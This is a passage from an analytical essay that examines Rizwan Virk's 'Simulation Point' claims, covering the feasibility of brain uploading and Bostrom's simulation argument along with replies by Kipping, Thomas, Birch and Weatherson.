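Virk described copying a mind into a computer by reproducing every neuron and connection in the brain, the method favoured by believers such as the futurist Ray Kurzweil. He said that the brain has 10¹² neurons and 10¹⁵ connections, and that Kurzweil expected us to manage the copying by 2045.

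Virk's figure for neurons is about twelve times too high. In 2009, Frederico Azevedo, Suzana Herculano-Houzel and colleagues counted the cells in four human brains and found an average of 86 billion neurons, or 8.6 × 10¹⁰. His figure for connections is at the upper end of the usual estimates of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵. The lower neuron count doesn't make the job much easier, because most of the work is in the connections.

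To map a brain, researchers cut preserved tissue into very thin slices, photograph each slice with an electron microscope, and use software to trace every fibre from slice to slice. In 2024 the FlyWire project published a map of an adult fruit fly's whole brain, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons. The same year, a team from Harvard and Google published a map of one cubic millimetre of human brain, which took up 1.4 million gigabytes. At that rate, a map of a whole human brain would take up more than a trillion gigabytes.

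A map of a brain's connections is also not enough to simulate it. The map shows which neurons connect, but gives only indirect evidence of how strongly they affect one another, or how those effects change as the animal learns. Biologists have had a nearly complete wiring diagram of the roundworm *C. elegans* and its 302 neurons since 1986, but they still can't simulate everything the worm does.

Simulating the fly has gone better in one respect. In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the FlyWire map into a simulation, using a very simple model of each neuron. When they switched on the simulated cells that taste sugar, the simulation correctly predicted many of the cells that real flies use in feeding. This result supports the view that wiring matters most, but a simulation that predicts a feeding reflex is not yet a copy of a particular fly.

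Virk's example was a simulation of "the neurons in a rat's brain". The best-known simulation of that kind, which the Blue Brain Project published in 2015, covered about 31,000 neurons, while a rat's brain has around 200 million.

Suppose somebody solves all these problems and the copy wakes up and starts talking. People disagree about whether it would be conscious. Chalmers thinks it could be, and PC Gamer's *Of course AI NPCs 'can be conscious and can have feelings'* reports him taking the same view of game characters. His best-known argument imagines surgeons replacing a person's neurons one at a time with chips that respond exactly as the neurons did, so the person's behaviour never changes. If consciousness disappeared, it would have to either vanish when a single neuron was replaced or fade while the person went on sincerely describing bright colours. Chalmers finds both implausible,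 so he concludes that the person with a brain full of chips would still be conscious.

One objection is that such chips are impossible. Godfrey-Smith argues that neurons not only pass signals along fixed connections but also take part in electrical rhythms that spread across large regions of the brain. He thinks these rhythms may be part of what makes experience possible. A chip that did both might have to be very much like a neuron. Another objection comes from the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory, which holds that consciousness depends on how the physical parts of a system affect one another. On this theory, a program on an ordinary computer would have next to no consciousness, whatever it did.

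Talking to the copy wouldn't show whether it was conscious. It would say it was conscious in either case, because it would be reproducing a brain that says so.

"Download" also suggests that the mind moves, and Virk speaks of taking our consciousness and putting it into a computer. If the scan left the original brain intact, there would be two people who remembered the same childhood. That matters greatly to someone hoping to survive death, but it makes little difference to the Simulation Point. A simulated world needs inhabitants with minds, but those minds need not be copies of anyone's. If a program can be conscious, builders might create such minds by developing stage 9 characters, without ever scanning a brain.

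### How far away is the Simulation Point?

Virk's estimates have changed several times:

| Date | How far along | Time remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | About stage 5 | 100 to 200 years at most |
| February 2022 | No figure | Much less than his earlier "hundred years or more" |
| May 2022 | About halfway | About 100 or 200 years |
| 2025 | More than two-thirds, or almost 70% | Probably within 50 years, 100 at most |

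Virk's two forecasts from 2022 don't agree. In Scientific American, he wrote that Silicon Valley's enthusiasm for the metaverse would get us to the Simulation Point much sooner than he had first thought. Three months later, in RNZ's *Are we already living in the Metaverse?* (2022), he returned to his original range. VentureBeat reports a third estimate from him, 2050 or at the latest 2099.

The percentages seem more precise, but they are hard to turn into years. Virk told Harbinger that in 2019 he had thought we were perhaps halfway. Going from 50 to 70 percent in six years would put the Simulation Point in about 2034 if progress continued at the same rate. Virk expects it to take several decades longer, so he must expect progress to slow.

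Measuring progress by the number of stages completed gives Pong the same weight as copying a human mind. Engineers finished the early stages with faster chips and better programs, and they knew what success would look like, but nobody knows how to check whether the result of stage 10 is conscious.

The stages haven't arrived in order. Virk pointed out to Harbinger that AI, his ninth stage, has moved faster than stages 7 and 8. He also said we don't need all of the stages, and that he listed them so that someone could build the full Matrix, with players connected to it.

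How far we are from the Simulation Point therefore depends on which kind of simulation we want to build. For a world with human players, the main work left is feeding a whole simulated world into a living brain. Researchers have so far produced only flashes, dots and some letters, and better chatbots do little to help. A world of artificial people needs no brain interface, and its characters may soon behave well enough, but it would have no conscious inhabitants if programs can't have experiences.

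## From the Simulation Point to the claim that we are simulated

Virk thinks that if we will one day be able to build something like the Matrix, we are probably in one already. He takes the reasoning from Bostrom's 2003 paper, but Bostrom's conclusion is weaker. It leaves open whether anyone able to run such simulations would want to, which can matter as much as whether the technology exists.

### Bostrom's argument

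Bostrom begins by assuming substrate independence, the idea that a mind can run on a computer as well as on a brain. He needs to assume only that a computer would be conscious if it reproduced the computation in a human brain in enough detail, perhaps down to each synapse (the junction between two neurons). He doesn't assume that behaving like a person or passing the Turing test is enough to make a program conscious.

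Some civilizations may reach what he calls the posthuman stage, where they have most of the technology that physical law allows and can turn planets into computers. By his estimates of computing cost, such a civilization could run a huge number of ancestor simulations. He argues that at least one of these propositions must then be true:

1. Almost no civilizations at our level reach the posthuman stage.
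2. Almost no posthuman civilizations are interested in running ancestor simulations.
3. Almost all people with experiences like ours live in simulations.

The reason is a simple formula for f_sim, the fraction of all people with human-type experiences who live in simulations:

f_sim = (f_P × f_I × N_I) / (f_P × f_I × N_I + 1)

- f_P is the fraction of human-level civilizations that survive to reach the posthuman stage.
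- f_I is the share of posthuman civilizations where the society as a whole, or at least somebody with enough resources, wants to run ancestor simulations.
- N_I is the average number of ancestor simulations that an interested civilization runs.

Multiplying the three together gives the number of simulated histories for every real one, and the 1 stands for the real one. Population drops out because Bostrom assumes that a simulated history has as many people in it, on average, as a real one. (In 2011 he and Marcin Kulczycki published a correction for the case where the civilizations that run simulations had unusually small populations beforehand.)

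Imagine 100 billion civilizations at our level. One percent of them become posthuman, and each interested one runs a million simulations. The only difference between the two columns is how many are interested:

| | f_I = 0.1 | f_I = 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|---|
| Civilizations at our level | 100 billion | 100 billion |
| Posthuman civilizations | 1 billion | 1 billion |
| Civilizations that run simulations | 100 million | 1 |
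| Ancestor simulations | 100 trillion | 1 million |
| f_sim | about 0.999 | about 0.00001 |

The technology is the same in both columns. In the second, one civilization runs a million simulations, but there are 100,000 real histories for each simulation. Virk told Digital Trends that if just one civilization reaches the Simulation Point, we are probably simulated. That is true only if that civilization runs far more simulations than there are real civilizations.

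Bostrom uses what he calls a bland indifference principle to get from the fraction to a probability. If 60 percent of people carry a stretch of DNA that has no noticeable effect, and you have never had your DNA tested, you should be 60 percent confident that you carry it. Likewise, if you knew that 99.9 percent of people like you were simulated, and nothing about your life suggested whether you were one of them, you should be 99.9 percent confident that you were.

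None of this establishes which of the three propositions is true. In 2003 Bostrom thought it sensible to divide our confidence roughly evenly among them, which gives the simulation hypothesis about one chance in three. Virk reports that Bostrom later lowered this to around 20 percent. In his 2025 FAQ, Bostrom gives it a "substantial probability" but prefers not to name a number. He adds that many people who accept the argument find it obvious which proposition is true, but they don't all pick the same one.

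### How the Simulation Point differs from the posthuman stage

Virk treats the two thresholds as roughly the same, but they differ in ways that affect the count of simulated people. Bostrom counts only people who have experiences, so a trillion convincing characters without experiences would add nothing to f_sim.

The posthuman stage also involves far more computing power. A civilization might reach the Simulation Point by devoting all its resources to one Great Simulation. If N_I is 1 instead of a million in the first column of the table, f_sim falls from 99.9 percent to 0.1 percent. Virk assumes that a civilization could create new worlds "with the click of a button". A game can be copied that easily, but each copy still needs a computer to run on.

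Bostrom gives no timetable, and says his argument works equally well if the posthuman stage is hundreds of thousands of years away. Virk's dates matter for a different argument, which he made in Scientific American in 2022. He argues that if we can get from the first computers to the Simulation Point in about a century, and the universe is billions of years old, then another civilization has probably done so already. This inference is reasonable if other civilizations exist, but he gives no evidence that they do.

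Bostrom's argument doesn't require any civilization to have reached the Simulation Point before us, because he counts everyone who will ever live. If our descendants run ancestor simulations in the year 5000, the people inside will think they are living in the 21st century, and we could be those people. Bostrom agrees that we might instead be the first generation, with all the simulations still to come. But if everyone, real and simulated, guessed that they were in the first generation, almost all of them would be wrong.

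Virk also wants the argument to cover players who enter the simulation from outside, as in the RPG version, but Bostrom's formula doesn't count them. Connecting a player to a virtual world adds no new mind, because the player already has one outside. A planet of ten billion people can supply at most ten billion players at a time, however many worlds it builds. Simulated lives could still outnumber real ones if each player lived many of them, like the boy in *Rick and Morty* who lived 55 years as Roy in a moment. But Virk would then have to count lives instead of minds, and explain why players would live so many. As it stands, the statistics mostly support the NPC version.

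### Counting worlds instead of minds

At a conference in 2016, Elon Musk put the odds that we are in base reality at one in billions. Virk points out that Musk was comparing one real world with billions of simulated ones, whereas Bostrom compares real minds with simulated minds. Virk calls Musk's version the "simplified simulation argument" and used it himself in 2022.

Counting worlds and counting minds give the same probability that we are simulated if every world has the same number of people, but can give very different probabilities otherwise. Suppose there is one real world with ten billion people and 1,000 simulated worlds, each with a single conscious inhabitant surrounded by unconscious characters. The chance that we are simulated is 99.9 percent if we count worlds, but one in ten million if we count minds. Bostrom calculates that there would have to be about 100 billion one-person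 simulations like these for every ancestor simulation before most simulated people lived in one-person simulations.

Virk's version needs extra care here because his definition of the Simulation Point relies heavily on how characters behave. A world full of excellent chatbots would count as simulated, but nobody could find themselves living in it.

### Virk's rule

In 2019 Virk told Digital Trends that the chance we are in a simulation was "somewhere between 50 and 100 percent". By 2025 he had settled on about 70 percent. He estimates the probability that we are simulated as roughly the probability that we can reach the Simulation Point, minus a small amount for extra uncertainty. If we were certain we could reach it, and the extra uncertainty was one percentage point, the chance would be 99 percent. If we can never reach it, Virk says, the chance is "basically zero".

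Virk's 70 percent comes from the ten stages. He judges that we are more than two-thirds of the way through them, and concludes that we are at least 67 percent likely to be able to finish. But the share of the stages we have completed is not the probability that we can complete the rest, because one of those remaining may be impossible. Virk also says he is "fairly certain" we will get there eventually, which sounds like more than 70 percent.

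The rule also leaves out willingness. Virk combines Bostrom's first two propositions into one possibility, that civilizations either never reach the Simulation Point or reach it and decide not to build simulations. This is sensible, because there are no simulations in either case. But he then estimates only the chance that we can reach the Simulation Point. Suppose this chance is 0.7 and, purely for illustration, that there is a 0.5 chance that anyone with the ability runs a great many simulations. The probability that such simulations exist is then 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, and the probability that we are in one is just under that. Virk's "small" uncertainty would have to be about 35 percentage points to account for the difference from 0.7.

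Bostrom agrees with Virk that progress counts as evidence. If we came close to technological maturity with no serious danger in sight, the first proposition would become less likely and the other two more likely. But if we start with a third of our confidence in each proposition, then rule out the first and change nothing else, we are left with half on "nobody wants to" and half on "we are simulated". So even if we were certain that civilizations reached the posthuman stage, the probability that we are simulated would be 50 percent, whereas Virk's rule gives 99 percent.

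Virk told Digital Trends that the builders of a simulation might want to see where a civilization ends up, for example whether it destroys itself, and that players might enjoy doing things they wouldn't do in their own world. Bostrom thinks these motives might not last. Posthumans might already know too much to learn anything from an ancestor simulation, and they could get pleasure more efficiently by stimulating the brain directly. They might also ban such simulations because of the suffering inside them.

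However, Bostrom points out that for ancestor simulations to be rare, almost every posthuman civilization would have to lose interest in them or enforce a ban, even against its richest individuals. This supports Virk's argument, and 0.5 may well be too low. But any estimate is still a guess about what very alien people would want, and progress in virtual reality headsets doesn't help us make that guess.

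Virk's "basically zero" is harder to defend. If we destroyed ourselves in 2090, we would never reach the Simulation Point, but a more careful civilization might have reached it long before. Our failure would only be some evidence that civilizations like ours tend to fail. Zero would be right if we failed because such simulations are impossible for anyone, which may be what Virk means. But we could discover only that they are impossible under our own physics, and Virk argues that the physics outside a simulation may be nothing like ours.

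We might even fail to reach the Simulation Point *because* we are simulated. Bostrom notes that simulations inside simulations would use up the builders' computing power, so the builders might prevent them. Most civilizations would then be simulated ones that never run a simulation of their own. In that case, a simulated civilization should expect never to reach the Simulation Point.

### Kipping's answer of just under one half

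The astronomer Kipping (2020), in *A Bayesian Approach to the Simulation Argument*, also merged Bostrom's first two propositions. He then gave equal probability to two hypotheses: that nobody ever runs simulations with conscious people in them, and that somebody does. If somebody does, and there are N simulated realities, then N out of N + 1 realities are simulated. The probability that we are simulated is therefore

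½ × N / (N + 1)

The probability that we are simulated is 25 percent with one simulation and 49.95 percent with 1,000. It approaches but never reaches 50 percent as the number of simulations grows. The result barely changes if we account for not having built such a simulation ourselves yet.

Bostrom accepts the calculation but disputes its starting point. In Scientific American's *Do We Live in a Simulation?*, he says that one could just as well give each of his three original propositions a probability of one third, or divide up the possibilities some other way and "get any result one wishes". In the same article, Kipping replies to Musk that one in billions is right only if you assume the first two propositions are false, which nobody is entitled to do.

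Virk's rule has the same form as Kipping's, but uses about 0.7 instead of one half. His best reply to Kipping is that an even split is for people with no evidence, and advances in AI now give us some. That is a good reason to move away from 50 percent. But Kipping's half is the probability that somebody runs the simulations, which requires willingness as well as ability, and Virk has evidence only about ability. Scientific American also reports that Kipping himself would go below one half because he thinks simpler explanations are more likely to be right.

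Kipping and Bostrom both say that if we built such a simulation, we would have to conclude that we are almost certainly simulated, and Virk puts the probability at 99 percent. The philosopher Thomas (2021) questions this in *Simulation Expectation*. In his example, people in base reality run 100 simulated worlds, each of which runs 100 more, and those run none. That makes 10,101 worlds, of which only 101 run simulations. All but one of those 101 are simulated, so a civilization that runs simulations is 99 percent likely to be simulated, as Virk says. But if its people already knew how many simulations there were, they should have been 99.99 percent sure they were simulated before they ran any, so for them running a simulation is slight evidence of being real.

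If the builders never let simulated people run simulations, only base reality would contain simulations, and building one would prove that we are in base reality. So the 99 percent figure depends on simulated civilizations being allowed to run their own simulations, and Bostrom suspects that most are not.

### Can evidence from inside a simulation count?

We learned everything we know about computers by observing this world. If this world is simulated, those observations may give us no information about the world outside, including how many people live there or what their machines can do. The philosopher Birch raises an objection of this kind in *On the simulation argument and selective skepticism*.

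Bostrom answers that at least one of the three propositions holds whether or not we are in a simulation. If we are, then simulations exist, and he takes the third proposition to be true. If we are not, our evidence about computing is sound, and the argument works as before.

This defends Bostrom's argument, but Virk needs more, because he uses our technology to argue for the third proposition in particular. Thomas offers a way to do that. He asks us to assume, for the moment, that we are *not* simulated, so that we can trust our evidence, and then to estimate how many simulated people there are for each real one. In his example, there is a 90 percent chance that there are none and a 10 percent chance that there are 100. The average is 10, and Thomas proves that the odds that we are simulated are then at least 10 to 1. The unlikely case dominates these odds because it has 100 simulated people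 for each real one, all with the same evidence as ours.

On this reasoning, the 0.35 above could support a much higher figure. If there is a 35 percent chance, assuming we are real, that there are 1,000 simulated people for each real one, the odds that we are simulated are at least 350 to 1.

This result depends heavily on the 35 percent being an estimate that assumes we are real. Without that assumption, the probability that we are simulated stays just under 35 percent. Virk doesn't say whether his estimate makes it. Thomas's argument supports a high probability better than anything Virk offers, but it doesn't justify Virk's rule, because the result no longer depends much on how likely we are to reach the Simulation Point. Even a 1 percent chance of a million simulated people for each real one would give odds of 10,000 to 1 that we are simulated.

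### Do simulated people have the same evidence?

Bostrom and Thomas both rely on the claim that nothing we know counts much in favour of our being real. In *Are You a Sim?*, the philosopher Weatherson (2003) challenged this claim with a puzzle and then with a more direct argument.

In Weatherson's puzzle, a perfectly rational woman named Rat knows that more than 90 percent of people like her are simulated. Last night she stubbed her toe while drinking vodka, watching baseball and thinking about Bostrom's argument, and she is fairly sure that no other human has had an evening quite like it. Weatherson calls anyone a "suman" who is either a human who has had such an evening or a simulated person who hasn't. Almost nobody has had such an evening, so more than 85 percent of people are sumans, but Rat doesn't know whether she is one.

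If Rat matches her confidence to the percentages, she must be over 90 percent sure that she is simulated and over 85 percent sure that she is a suman, and therefore more than 75 percent sure that she is both. But a simulated suman did not have that evening, and Rat knows that she did.

The natural reply is that Bostrom's principle applies only when we have no relevant information, and Rat's evening is obviously relevant to whether she is a suman, because Weatherson built it into the definition. Weatherson answers that this doesn't solve the problem, because we still need a reason to think that her evening, and everything else she has experienced, has no bearing on whether she is simulated. It isn't enough that we have no reason to think it is relevant.

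His more direct argument is that evidence may include more than experience. A person who sees a dagger and a simulated person who seems to see one may have identical experiences, but on some theories of knowledge, the first person's evidence includes the dagger itself. Real people could then reasonably be confident that they are real, because they would have evidence that simulated people lack, even though neither could tell the difference.

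Bostrom (2005), in *The simulation argument*, replied to Weatherson. As Thomas explains the reply, if most people are simulated, then illusions are widespread, and someone who knows this can't take appearances at face value. Similarly, if you knew that 999 out of every 1,000 banknotes were undetectable forgeries, you couldn't claim to know that yours was genuine, even if it were.

The reply is convincing for someone who knows that most people are simulated. Thomas points out that the case is less clear when we only think this possible, as Virk does. He gives the example of the size of the universe. We seem to know that the universe is billions of years old and mostly lifeless, and it would be strange for anyone to simulate so much empty space. If we do know this, it is evidence that we are real. Virk can answer that a program which renders only what somebody observes would make the universe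 look just as big, so we know only how it looks. Thomas tentatively takes a similar view but admits that he has no compelling argument for it.
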